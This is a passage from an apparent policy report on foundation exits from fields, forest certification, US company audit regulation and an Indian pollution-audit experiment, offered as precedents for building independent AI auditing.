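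Whitaker's long notice probably helped less than it first appears. Its trustees planned the closure for 15 years and gave the field at least seven years' notice. Hewlett ended its programme 14 months after deciding to, but some grants, such as the one to the community mediators, lasted into 2006, so those grantees had more than two years' notice. Whitaker's extra years were valuable because it had other funders to persuade and universities to sign up. A mediation group with no other funders to approach would have gained less from another five years.

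Counting a field's donors also does little to show how secure it is. Whitaker was by far the leading private funder of biomedical engineering, so that field looked dangerously dependent on one foundation. Several large foundations funded conflict resolution at one time or another. Foundations tend to change their priorities, and several can lose interest in a subject together, so a field may be less secure with five foundations behind it than with one university that offers a popular degree in it.

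Two cases are too few to separate these influences properly. Whitaker also spent more than four times as much as Hewlett, and it backed a subject that produces things hospitals buy. Even if Hewlett had copied Whitaker's exit exactly, it would have had no equivalent of the NIH to hand its research over to. It might have done better by starting on certification and membership income ten years earlier, but only if clients cared whether a mediator was certified.

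### Did conflict resolution shrink or get absorbed?

On a more favourable view, conflict resolution succeeded so well that it no longer needed to be a separate cause. Since 1998, federal law has required every federal district court to offer people in civil cases some alternative to a trial, such as mediation. Companies pay private mediators to settle contract disputes, and many divorcing couples use them too. Kriesberg, in *Routledge Companion to Peace and Conflict Studies*, describes academic centres in the United States and many other countries that offer courses and degrees, charities that train people, and government agencies that provide services. Someone who learned mediation from a Hewlett-supported group in 1990 might now work for a court and not think of herself as part of a movement.

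This is a good argument, and it would make Hewlett's claim of self-sufficiency partly right. If the aim was to get more people to settle disputes without a trial or a fight, it matters little whether the associations prospered. Conflict resolution also changed what courts do, and many richer fields have had less practical effect.

But when new employers absorb a field, they keep only the parts they want. A court with a long waiting list has a reason to pay for mediators who settle cases quickly, but much less reason to pay for research on whether those settlements are fair or still hold five years later. Hewlett funded such research until the end, including $300,000 in 2004 to evaluate environmental mediation by state and federal agencies. Employers also have much less reason to pay for mediation of neighbourhood disputes, where the people involved often can't pay, or for a common standard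 of competence, which benefits everyone a little but no single buyer very much. Bioethics narrowed in much the same way after the foundations that funded it left.

So paid mediation probably did well after Hewlett left, while the shared institutions that made it a field lost money they had no obvious way to replace. How much those institutions shrank is uncertain, and some may have declined for reasons unrelated to Hewlett's exit.

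### What research on exits recommends

Foundations often leave fields, but few people have studied how they do it. Kibbe (2017) found little research on the subject and presented *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* as a modest contribution to filling the gap. She interviewed 19 people about more than a dozen exits. Her advice covers how a foundation decides and plans to leave, how its leaders behave, how clearly it tells grantees what is happening, and how it uses its last grants.

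Atlantic Philanthropies (2019) published a survey in which about 70% of non-profit groups said that no single foundation's money was critical to them, yet 80% had changed their programmes after a foundation left. Groups may overestimate how well they can manage without a donor, or the programme changes may often be fairly minor. Groups in the survey also struggled to replace a foundation's last grant when it was for general operating costs. This casts some doubt on the common view that unrestricted money is the most helpful final grant, and it fits the situation of the community mediators. A restricted grant would not necessarily have been better, since the money for rent would have run out sooner.

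Grantees gave higher ratings to foundations that left because they were closing or had changed strategy than to those that left for other reasons. Whitaker and Hewlett would both have been in the higher-rated group, so the ratings may reflect whether grantees accepted the explanation more than whether their work survived.

*When Shift Happens* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2025), written by staff at three American foundations, is the newest attempt at a set of rules for funders' exits. It sets out seven elements of a responsible exit, intended to leave the remaining organisations able to carry on, and warns that a badly run exit can take grantees by surprise. A Center for Effective Philanthropy post about the framework adds that funders have the power and distance to avoid much of the harm, while grantees may have to cut services or close. The MacArthur Foundation, another large American donor,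 says in its guidance that it may spread an exit over two to three years to limit the damage.

Most of this advice is sensible, and a donor would need a good reason to ignore it, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes largely from interviews, opinion surveys and the experience of foundation staff. Grantees who hope for more money from the same donors may hold back criticism, and groups that closed are hard to interview. Bell and colleagues draw partly on their own careers and invite others to improve on their framework. A stronger test would track the budgets and staff of similar groups for five or ten years after their donors left, and compare exits with different lengths of notice or types of final grant.

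Hewlett's exit suggests why leaving considerately may not be enough to sustain a field. The foundation gave notice, made generous final grants, paid for planning and tried to recruit other funders, which covers much of the advice on how funders should leave. But its grantees lacked a paying client, and finding one would have taken years, starting before anyone at the foundation thought of leaving.

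## Foundations built a system of forest certification and met rival labels

In the 1990s, a group of American foundations helped set up the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which writes rules for managing forests and lets outside inspectors certify the forests that follow them. The foundations also paid for efforts to persuade shops to ask for certified wood, so that the inspectors would have clients. This is the closest precedent for a profession of AI auditors, because donors deliberately built a system of outside inspection in which the inspected company pays. By 2019, FSC certificates covered more than 200 million hectares, about 5% of the world's forest. A rival label created by the forest industry covered 320 million hectares.

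### Why governments didn't do it

By the late 1980s television had made the destruction of tropical forests a public issue, and manufacturers were labelling their wood "sustainable" with little to support the claim. *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2005), by the forester who became the FSC's first executive director, describes several failed attempts to create a more credible label. The campaign group Friends of the Earth started a seal of approval in Britain in 1987, but many companies earned it just by selling no tropical timber, and the group dropped it in 1990.

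In 1989, Britain asked the International Tropical Timber Organization, where exporting and importing countries meet, to study a timber label. After strong objections from Malaysia, supported by Indonesia and Cameroon, Britain removed every mention of certification from the proposal's aims. The 1992 Rio Earth Summit then failed to produce a forest treaty. Wairiu (2006) writes that many environmental groups, private foundations and their allies decided to bypass negotiations between governments and created forest certification instead.

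### How a forest gets its label

The FSC sets ten principles for forest managers and leaves inspection to separate organisations called certifiers. The principles require managers to obey the law, respect the rights of indigenous peoples and work to a written plan, among other things. National groups of foresters, campaigners and companies add details for their own countries. A forest owner applies to a certifier, which sends auditors to the site, as the FSC explains. According to Preferred by Nature (2024), a certificate lasts five years and depends on an audit every year.

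A second kind of certificate covers companies that handle the wood after it leaves the forest. If a certified forest sells logs to a sawmill, which sells planks to a furniture maker, both companies need a certificate showing that they keep track of certified wood. Otherwise, the finished table can't carry the FSC label.

Assurance Services International examines FSC's certifiers every year and can suspend those that fall short, according to FSC's *Certification system*. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to do roughly the same for AI.

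Forest managers and certifiers each pay the body that checks them. Forest managers pay certifiers for the first assessment and later audits, according to FAO's *Sustainable Forest Management (SFM) Toolbox*, and certifiers pay the FSC an annual fee, according to FSC's *Certification Resources*.

The first certifier, a New York non-profit group called the Rainforest Alliance, was at work before anyone supervised it. In 1990 it approved state plantations in Java using three criteria of its own. The FSC accredited its first four certifiers in February 1996, after FSC staff had visited most of the forests those certifiers had approved.

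### How the foundations divided the work

Fran Korten, a grant-maker at the Ford Foundation, had supported community forestry in Asia and wanted to bring certification to the United States. Candid's *Managing a Funder Collaborative* describes how she invited a colleague from the Pew Charitable Trusts to an early meeting of interested groups, who asked them whether they wanted to serve a small set of careful shoppers or change how Americans cut timber. The groups chose the second, and Korten concluded that Ford would need partners.

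The partners formed a loose alliance called the Funders Collaborative. Between 35 and 40 organisations took part, including foundations, non-profit groups and companies that sold certified wood, and they met twice a year. At the end of each three-day meeting, the grant-makers met privately, went through 10 to 20 problems one at a time and discussed what each funder could pay for. Michael Northrop of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund assigned one of his staff to work only on the collaborative. By his count, foundations started or funded "ten, maybe fifteen institutions".

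The foundations funded both the supply of certification and the demand for it. The MacArthur Foundation gave the FSC $100,000 in 1992 and $25,000 in 1993, before the FSC had an office, then $350,000 in 1996 and $425,000 in 1999. It gave another $150,000 in 1999 to prepare for growing demand for certification in the United States. To create that demand, it gave the Certified Forest Products Council, an American buyers' group, $180,000 in 1997 and $586,000 in 1999. The 1999 money for the Council included $31,000 for celebrity advertisements promoting the FSC.

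More than 40% of these MacArthur grants went to finding customers. Hartford, by contrast, had spent most of its geriatrics money on training. The Doris Duke Foundation gave $150,000 in 1998 to promote certification among landowners' cooperatives in Minnesota and Wisconsin, and $700,000 in 2001 to bring at least a million acres of forest under FSC rules. Ford and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund also made grants, so the foundations' total was larger than the sums listed here.

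Some of the money was meant to prevent opposition from other environmentalists. Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry* says that the fund supported the Western Ancient Forest Campaign and the Wilderness Society to educate local activists who might otherwise have been hostile. In his 2007 article *How Foundations Shape Social Movements*, the sociologist Tim Bartley argued that foundations influenced activists by building a new field around certification and drawing groups with very different tactics into it. On this view, a protester outside a shop and a forester writing standards were helping the same project, even if they disagreed.

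In *Certifying Forests and Factories*, Bartley (2003) treats donors as only part of the explanation for certification. He compares forestry with clothing, where private inspection schemes also appeared in the 1990s. He traces the schemes in both industries to campaigns against companies and to a political climate that favoured markets over government rules. Foundations found it easier to build certification because companies were already looking for a way to answer their critics.

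### Getting shops to ask

British shops were the first large group of buyers to ask for certified wood. B&Q, a home improvement chain, adopted a timber-buying policy in 1991 that supported certification. In early 1992 it and other companies joined a group run by the conservation charity WWF and promised to stop using wood from badly managed forests by the end of 1995. Synnott visited B&Q's suppliers in 1992 and found them willing to trace their wood but reluctant to spend much on it while only one customer was asking. As more retailers sent the same questions, suppliers came to treat answering them as a normal part of business.

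Public money also helped. According to the National Academies, USAID had given $10.7 million up to the 2007 financial year to its partnership with WWF's international network of buyers.

In the United States, campaigners concentrated on retailers because this had worked in parts of Europe. *Rainforest Radicals*, a history of the Rainforest Action Network (Benac 2026), opens with demonstrators dressed as rainforest birds gathering outside a new Home Depot store in Philadelphia in October 1998. In August 1999 Home Depot, the leading company in its industry, announced that it would stop selling wood from endangered forests and give preference to certified wood.

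Archambault, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, concluded that Home Depot's announcement had almost no effect on how many American timber companies sought FSC certification. Home Depot had promised a preference for certified wood but had not ruled out other wood. It also had only 12% of the American home improvement market, so a timber company could sell elsewhere. Archambault notes that the vast majority of Home Depot's suppliers rejected the FSC's process. The environmental group NRDC, which had received foundation grants to promote sustainable forestry, later complained that Home Depot had no commitment to FSC certification.

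Synnott offers a reason the same tactic worked better in Britain. Certification became prominent early in countries that imported much of their wood, such as Britain and the Netherlands, or exported much of it, such as Sweden. It took longer in the United States, France and Germany, which supplied more of their own wood. An importer can switch to another country's forests fairly easily, and an exporter has to worry about foreign customers.

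The campaigns' overall effect is hard to judge. Mongabay's *Do environmental advocacy campaigns drive successful forest conservation* (2018) found weaker scientific evidence for advocacy campaigns than for any other conservation method it reviewed, partly because no two campaigns are alike. Still, some producers thought the demand was real. A forester at the Canadian company Tembec told The Tyee (2009) that FSC certification was the most expensive kind "by a fairly wide margin" and didn't directly raise prices, but got the company in first with the best customers.

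### The industry's own labels

Forest companies that disliked the FSC's rules could create their own label. The American Forest and Paper Association set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). In 1999 European forest industry associations founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes.

*Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025) compares the two international labels, the FSC and PEFC. The FSC divides its members' votes among environmental, social and economic groups, and each group divides its share between richer and poorer countries. PEFC gives votes to national bodies and international members, many of them close to the industry. The FSC has minimum rules that apply everywhere, while PEFC lets each country write a standard and checks it against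 a common benchmark. A national standard can suit local conditions better, but it can also mostly describe what companies already do. The FSC also has stricter rules on auditors' independence.

Landowners often choose the cheaper label if customers accept both. By 2019 PEFC covered about 60% more forest than the FSC, but in fewer than half as many countries.

The FSC loosened its own rules as well, though mainly because the strict version was impractical. At first only products made entirely from certified wood could carry the label. In 1995 Synnott visited a Scottish factory that made board from recycled wood, sawmill waste and thinnings from thousands of properties. Its manager would start buying certified wood only if he got some credit before every supplier had a certificate. From 1997 the FSC let up to 75% of a product come from recycled material, and up to 30% of the rest from uncertified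 forests. A labelled product could therefore contain as little as 17.5% certified wood (70% of the remaining 25%). Some members thought this would ruin the label's credibility. Synnott defends the change on the grounds that a rule excluding most factories would have put no pressure on the forests that supplied them.

Competition among certifiers creates another risk, because owners choose which certifier to hire for an FSC certificate and a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. Yearly checks on certifiers reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the FSC collects fees from certifiers and so has its own reason to want more certificates. Company auditors face the same conflict of interest as certifiers, and their regulators have tried more remedies for it. Nobody seems to have measured how often the conflict leads forest certifiers to pass owners who should have failed.

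### Few certificates in the tropics

About 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America, according to Dröge and colleagues, although alarm about tropical forests had started the effort. Synnott objects that the FSC's founders agreed from the beginning to cover every kind of forest, not only tropical ones. He is right about its statutes, but many of its supporters had hoped it would do more for tropical forests.

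Conroy (2005), in *Certification Systems as Tools for Natural Asset Building*, suggests several reasons for the slow start. Tropical timber rarely carries a famous brand that campaigners can threaten. Legal loggers compete with illegal ones who have lower costs, and small community forests struggle to supply foreign buyers with enough of the right species. The first is probably fundamental, because the scheme depends on companies that fear for their reputations. Bartley says it relies on those reputations, campaigners' moral authority and auditors to do what governments normally would.

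The worst operators also have the most to lose from an inspection. In 1991 the owner of a logging company in Bolivia told Synnott how much he hated the idea of certification, while his company was cutting its most accessible mahogany as fast as it could. Even enforcing the existing law would have ended his business. A voluntary scheme cannot reach such a company unless its customers insist on certification.

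### Did certified forests fare better?

Owners who already log carefully can get a certificate cheaply, so certified forests might look healthier even if certification changed nothing. Researchers try to correct for this by matching, as in the study of palliative care's savings. They compare certified patches of forest with uncertified ones that have similar slopes, distances from a road and past forest loss, but they can't match for managers' attitudes.

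Dröge and colleagues summarise the main studies of this kind, nearly all of them on the FSC.

| Place | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Matched plots, before and after certification | 13% less conversion of natural forest to plantations |
| Indonesia | Villages with certified logging and similar villages without it | Less forest loss |
| Brazilian Amazon | Matched forests | Less deforestation |
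| Peru, 2018 study | Matched plots over time | 0.1% less forest loss in one of three regions |
| Peru, 2019 study | Matched logging concessions | No difference |
| Cameroon | Matched plots over time | 0.03% less forest loss in one of four regions |
| Mexico | Matched forests over time | No reduction |
| Sweden | Matched forests, FSC and PEFC | No reduction in forest degradation under either label |

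Rana and Sills (2024) say the favourable findings of their Brazilian study, *Inviting oversight*, aren't fully robust across regions. They think certification does most good where government is weak and the pressure to clear land is high, which is plausible and would help explain the result in Sweden. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva and colleagues (2015) observed that there was still almost no causal evidence on certification's effects more than twenty years after the FSC's founding. The null results also need careful interpretation, because a certificate has little deforestation to prevent in remote forests where few people clear land.

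Dröge and colleagues then ran a much broader test, using satellite data on more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019. They asked whether forest loss fell as the certified share of a country's forest rose, after allowing for income, population, corruption and other factors. They found no significant link for either label. Some earlier cross-country studies had found that the FSC helped, but those studies used governments' self-reported forest figures.

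A national comparison can easily miss a local benefit. If 2% of a country's forest were certified and certification halved the losses there, national losses would fall by only about 1%. The finding is therefore poor evidence that certification does nothing inside certified forests, though it is better evidence that certification at its present scale has not slowed deforestation nationally.

Satellite studies that count only lost trees also miss much of what happens under the canopy. In Gabon, researchers found narrower logging roads and trails in certified forest. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024) reports that wildlife does better in certified forests. Logging roads let hunters into forests that were once hard to reach, but certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers.

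Certification has probably improved how some companies log, and in a few places it has reduced clearing. The evidence doesn't support the larger hope that it would save tropical forests.

### The defenders' reply

Conroy argues that much of the FSC's influence lies beyond its own certificates. Companies that refused to join had to create their own standards, and most of these improved on the companies' earlier practices. If he is right, the FSC deserves some credit for the rival labels.

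Some evidence supports this. Clemson University's *Basics of Forest Certification* says that groups of forest owners who want the SFI label must now pass audits by an accredited outside certifier. In Britain, forest owners and environmental groups opposed each other until 1997. Large areas of Polish and Swedish forest then gained certificates, and the two sides negotiated a common British standard over the next 18 months. Both the FSC and PEFC endorse that standard, according to DAERA, Northern Ireland's environment department, so the same wood can carry either label.

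Conroy had taken over Korten's forestry grants at Ford, so he was partly defending his own work. His argument is also hard to test, because nobody knows what rules companies would have adopted under public pressure alone. Rivals copied the FSC's weak points, including the 17.5% minimum, along with its strong ones. One of the cross-country studies that credited the FSC with less deforestation found no such link for PEFC, although the study relied on governments' own figures. The FSC seems to have pushed other schemes to adopt stricter rules, but it is much less certain that forests under those schemes are in better condition as a result.

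### What the foundations could and couldn't control

The foundations decided which American organisations got started and made sure their grants complemented each other. They also gave companies confidence that the scheme would last, since a company might not back a label that could lose its only donor within a year.

The foundations had less control over the FSC itself. The Austrian government paid for the FSC's first office. In 1992 Austria's parliament passed a law requiring labels on tropical timber, but Austria made the labels voluntary after Indonesia and Malaysia protested. The government had already approved a budget for the labels, and WWF's Austrian branch persuaded it to spend part of that money on setting up the FSC.

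Donors also didn't decide how the FSC would govern itself. Its interim board wanted an organisation without members, because large assemblies are expensive and one faction might take them over. At the founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993, some campaigners objected to letting timber businesses take part at all. The board gave way when it became clear that people would not support a body in which they had no future say. Members got votes, with business limited at first to 25% of the total.

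The FSC's first general assembly, in 1996, nearly collapsed in argument. Observers who were helping to design the Marine Stewardship Council, a similar label for fish, advised against having members. Synnott thinks having members was worth the quarrels, because they gave the FSC broader support than any other forest label had. He is probably right, since companies could much more easily have dismissed a label that belonged to a few American foundations.

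Fees have given the FSC an income that doesn't depend on donors, which Hewlett's mediation groups mostly lacked. Bridgespan (2004), a consultancy for non-profits, had thought it highly likely that certification bodies would need continuing philanthropic support. But the forest owners and manufacturers who pay these fees joined voluntarily, so although the foundations could help pay for a strict standard and advertise it, they could not stop a timber company from choosing an easier one.

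## Company auditing grew by law, and an experiment tested who should pay

An American company that sells shares to the public must hire an independent accountant to examine its accounts, though it may raise the money without a lawyer or an investment bank, according to *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*, a speech from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises company auditors. Timber companies, by contrast, can switch forest labels or go without one. Congress created the audit requirement in 1933 and 1934, so company auditors have never needed donors to find them clients. But each company pays its own auditor, and for ninety years that has made it hard for outsiders to know how far to trust the audit.

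### A profession that already existed in 1933

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress wanted investors to have company accounts they could trust. The Securities Act of 1933 covered companies issuing new shares or bonds, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covered companies whose shares were already trading. Early drafts of the 1933 act called for an audit only if a company's figures looked doubtful, writes George Fritz, a curator for the SEC Historical Society. The Senate then considered having government employees audit all the companies.

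Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York accountants' society, persuaded the senators not to have government officials audit companies. In testimony described in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978), he argued that accountants who had worked for a company for 20 years could examine it faster and more cheaply than officials could, and he doubted that good accountants would leave private practice for a government job. The country had about 15,000 certified public accountants, who already audited 85% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Since April 1932, the exchange had asked almost every company applying for a listing to promise yearly audits.

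The auditing profession existed before the law. Accountants had a standard textbook, first published in 1912, and the Federal Reserve had issued guidance on verifying companies' accounts in 1917 and 1929. Congress made the demand for audits permanent and extended it to companies that would never have volunteered for them. It could hardly have done this with only a few dozen qualified people in the country, but accountants, like the bioethicists of the 1970s, were already available when legislators needed them.

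Accountants were less ready than Carter implied. As late as 1938, their rules did not require them to check that a client's inventory existed. Wiesen concludes that Congress had little idea what auditors did, and the committee's chairman hurried Carter along while he was explaining it. The accountants' professional body published Wiesen's study, which makes this unflattering conclusion more credible.

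### How the client came to pay

Nobody seems to have designed the client-pays model. Before 1933, companies that wanted an audit hired an accountant and paid the bill, and Congress left that arrangement alone. Under the alternative the senators considered, the government would have used registration fees from companies to pay its own auditors. Wiesen thinks the fees would have bought only very limited audits. When the senators dropped government auditors, they also dropped the idea of paying auditors from a common pool, and they hardly discussed whether an accountant could be independent of the company paying him. Senator Alben Barkley came closest when he asked Carter who audited the auditors, and Carter replied, "Our conscience."

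An invented example shows how an auditor's financial interests can work against that conscience. An auditor makes a profit of $10,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five years, so the relationship is worth $50,000. This year the auditor finds a serious problem. If it reports the problem, there is an 80% chance that the client will hire someone else, an expected loss of $40,000. If it stays quiet, there is a 5% chance that a regulator will find out and take away its licence, which is worth $400,000, so the expected loss is $20,000. The auditor therefore expects to lose less money by staying quiet, even though nobody has offered a bribe.

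An auditor in this position can usually favor its client without lying, by accepting a doubtful explanation, testing a smaller sample or describing a large problem as a minor one. A reputation for being easy to deal with may also bring in new clients.

Defenders of the model reply that a reputation for honesty is valuable too, because investors put more trust in accounts signed by a strict firm. Auditors can also lose a great deal in court, since the 1933 act let investors sue them for negligence. Reputation and the risk of lawsuits both matter to some extent in company auditing, where a few large firms have famous names to protect, but they did not prevent a series of scandals.

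### From McKesson & Robbins to Enron

In 1938, managers at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, were found to have been stealing from it in a fraud run by the company's president. They had hidden the theft by inventing about $20 million of stock and customer debts. The company's auditor, Price Waterhouse, had neither inspected the stock nor written to the customers. PCAOB's *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech by a member of the oversight board, quotes Price Waterhouse's defence that the company had expressly told it to leave out some of these checks, and that the firm had let the president decide how far the audit should go.

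The profession soon made both checks compulsory, but clients could still hire and fire their auditors. After more scandals in the 1970s, the accountants' professional body headed off new legislation by arranging for audit firms to review one another. The chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces the two acts, predicted "mutual back scratching". In 25 years the reviewers never gave a major firm an adverse or even a qualified report. They gave Arthur Andersen a clean report after Enron, one of its clients, had admitted errors in its own accounts.

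Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using complicated transactions to hide its debts. Its auditor, Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. Selling other services to a client gives an auditor more to lose by reporting a problem. If the auditor in the invented example also made $12,000 a year from consulting for the same client, its expected loss from reporting the problem would rise from $40,000 to $88,000.

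Enron brought in only a small part of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose it, but the partners who handled the account depended on it more heavily. The board member's speech describes pay schemes at audit firms that required auditors to sell consulting to their clients and punished those who risked such sales by being too tough. An individual auditor can therefore depend heavily on one client even when the firm has hundreds.

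In 2000, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt tried to restrict consulting for audit clients, but the accounting profession fought him and Congress took its side. FindLaw's *The Enron Collapse and Auditor Independence* recounts that his successor, Harvey Pitt, who had been a lawyer for all the major accounting firms, maintained that auditor independence wasn't the problem. Pitt's past work is a reason to discount his opinion, but consulting can't be the only reason auditors give way to clients, because Price Waterhouse did so in the 1930s, long before consulting became a big business for auditors. The problem also extended well beyond Enron, as about a tenth of listed companies had to correct accounts they had already published between January 1997 and June 2002.

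In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and collapsed. Andersen did eventually suffer for its damaged reputation, but too late to help Enron's shareholders. Its collapse left only four very large audit firms, so regulators may hesitate to shut down another.

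### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously in 2002. It replaced audit firms' reviews of one another with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. The board decides who may audit public companies, writes auditing standards, investigates failures and imposes fines. It inspects firms with 100 or more public clients every year and the others at least once every three years, and it must publish the results. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy, so unlike the body that checks forest certifiers, it doesn't depend on fees from the firms it inspects.

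The act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, who have less reason to want a lenient report. But these directors act for the company, which can still dismiss its auditor. *Accounting's Big Lie*, an essay from the campaign group POGO, argues that the government should stop calling such auditors independent.

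Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to go further and require companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress declined. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. They counted Sarbanes-Oxley among the reforms that fell short.

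### What the board's inspectors find

The board's inspectors still find serious faults in many audits. They found problems in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024 and in nearly half the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Among audits of brokerage firms, the share was 66% in 2025, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

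The average audit is probably better than those inspected, because inspectors choose most audits by risk. As PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, a serious deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. Even so, readers of those accounts had less assurance than they thought.

The Big Four, which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market, have improved substantially. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the firms' audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives the 2025 rates as 5% for Deloitte and for Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

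George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the board for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in one year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14–17%, and he puts the odds of a fall this large by chance at 1 in 14,000. In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Audit firms can privately ask the board to remove findings from a draft report, and Kramer suspects that some succeeded. Ernst & Young's rate fell furthest, from 28% to 5%. The board's new chairman used to work there, and Kramer wants to know whether he recused himself from that report.

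Kramer admits that he is speculating. His calculation rules out luck, but it doesn't show whether audits got better, inspectors became more lenient, or they chose less risky audits to inspect. Some of the improvement came before the new members arrived in February 2026. In September 2025, the acting chairman told investors that early results for that year showed fewer serious flaws at six large firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). The audits probably did get better, but it is hard to judge from outside by how much. Even an inspection body with legal powers and its own income is vulnerable if the government that appoints its members loses interest in strict inspection.

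### Testers who worked for insurers

Product testing in the United States, by contrast, began with money from fire insurers. Electric light was spreading quickly, and insurers were paying for the fires that bad wiring caused. In 1894 they funded William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to start testing electrical equipment in Chicago. His laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901.

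Insurers had good reason to want accurate tests. Suppose a group of them covers 10,000 shops that are about to install a new lamp. If the lamp causes one extra fire a year in every 1,000 shops and each fire costs $5,000, a laboratory that wrongly approves it will cost the insurers backing it $50,000 a year. Wrongly rejecting a safe lamp is expensive too, because the insurers would turn away good customers or charge them too much. A manufacturer, by contrast, gains from approval whether or not the lamp is safe.

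Insurers also had good reason to share one laboratory, since an insurer that paid for its own tests would have helped its competitors too. Their money was seed funding, much like a foundation's, but the insurers wanted to use the results themselves, so they had no reason to leave once the laboratory was established.

This incentive has limits. Insurers have little reason to pay for tests of a danger that falls on people without insurance, because they don't cover those losses. They also rely on claims to learn what is dangerous. Fires are common enough that a bad lamp shows up in the claims within a year or two, but a danger that causes one disaster in 50 years would not. And insurers can sometimes raise their prices instead of finding out what is wrong.

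Underwriters Laboratories later came to depend on manufacturers' fees, so it too is paid by the companies whose products it tests. Insurers, building inspectors and shops restrain it, because they rely on its mark and could stop accepting it. A lenient test would be worth little to a manufacturer if these groups lost confidence in the mark.

### Factories that chose their own inspectors

The best test of what happens when clients no longer choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required the more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

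Hardly anyone believed the reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently saved money by not taking the measurements.

Duflo and her colleagues Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to try something else in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to have such an audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones with four parts:

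- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

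Random assignment changes the incentives for the auditor with the $50,000 client. If a lottery picks next year's auditor and the client can't dismiss this year's, the auditor loses no business by reporting a problem. Staying silent still carries the expected loss of $20,000, so the auditor is now better off financially by reporting. The client could still offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed $20,000. If spot checks raised the chance of detection from 5% to 20%, the bribe would have to exceed $80,000.

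### What the auditors reported

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. Auditors reported that 7% of the old-rules plants were over the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, while the colleges found readings in that range at only 19%. A reading just below the limit is legal and attracts no attention, so an auditor who hadn't measured anything would have reason to report one.

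The results for all the air and water pollutants together, worked out from the published estimates, show how much the new rules changed.

| | Readings truly over the limit | Readings reported over the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 44.3% | 15.5% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 38.5% | 33.1% | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and the same firm reported more violations at plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

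Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under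 the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, and they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether random assignment, central payment, spot checks or accuracy bonuses helped most, and it doesn't prove that a central pool makes auditors honest on its own.

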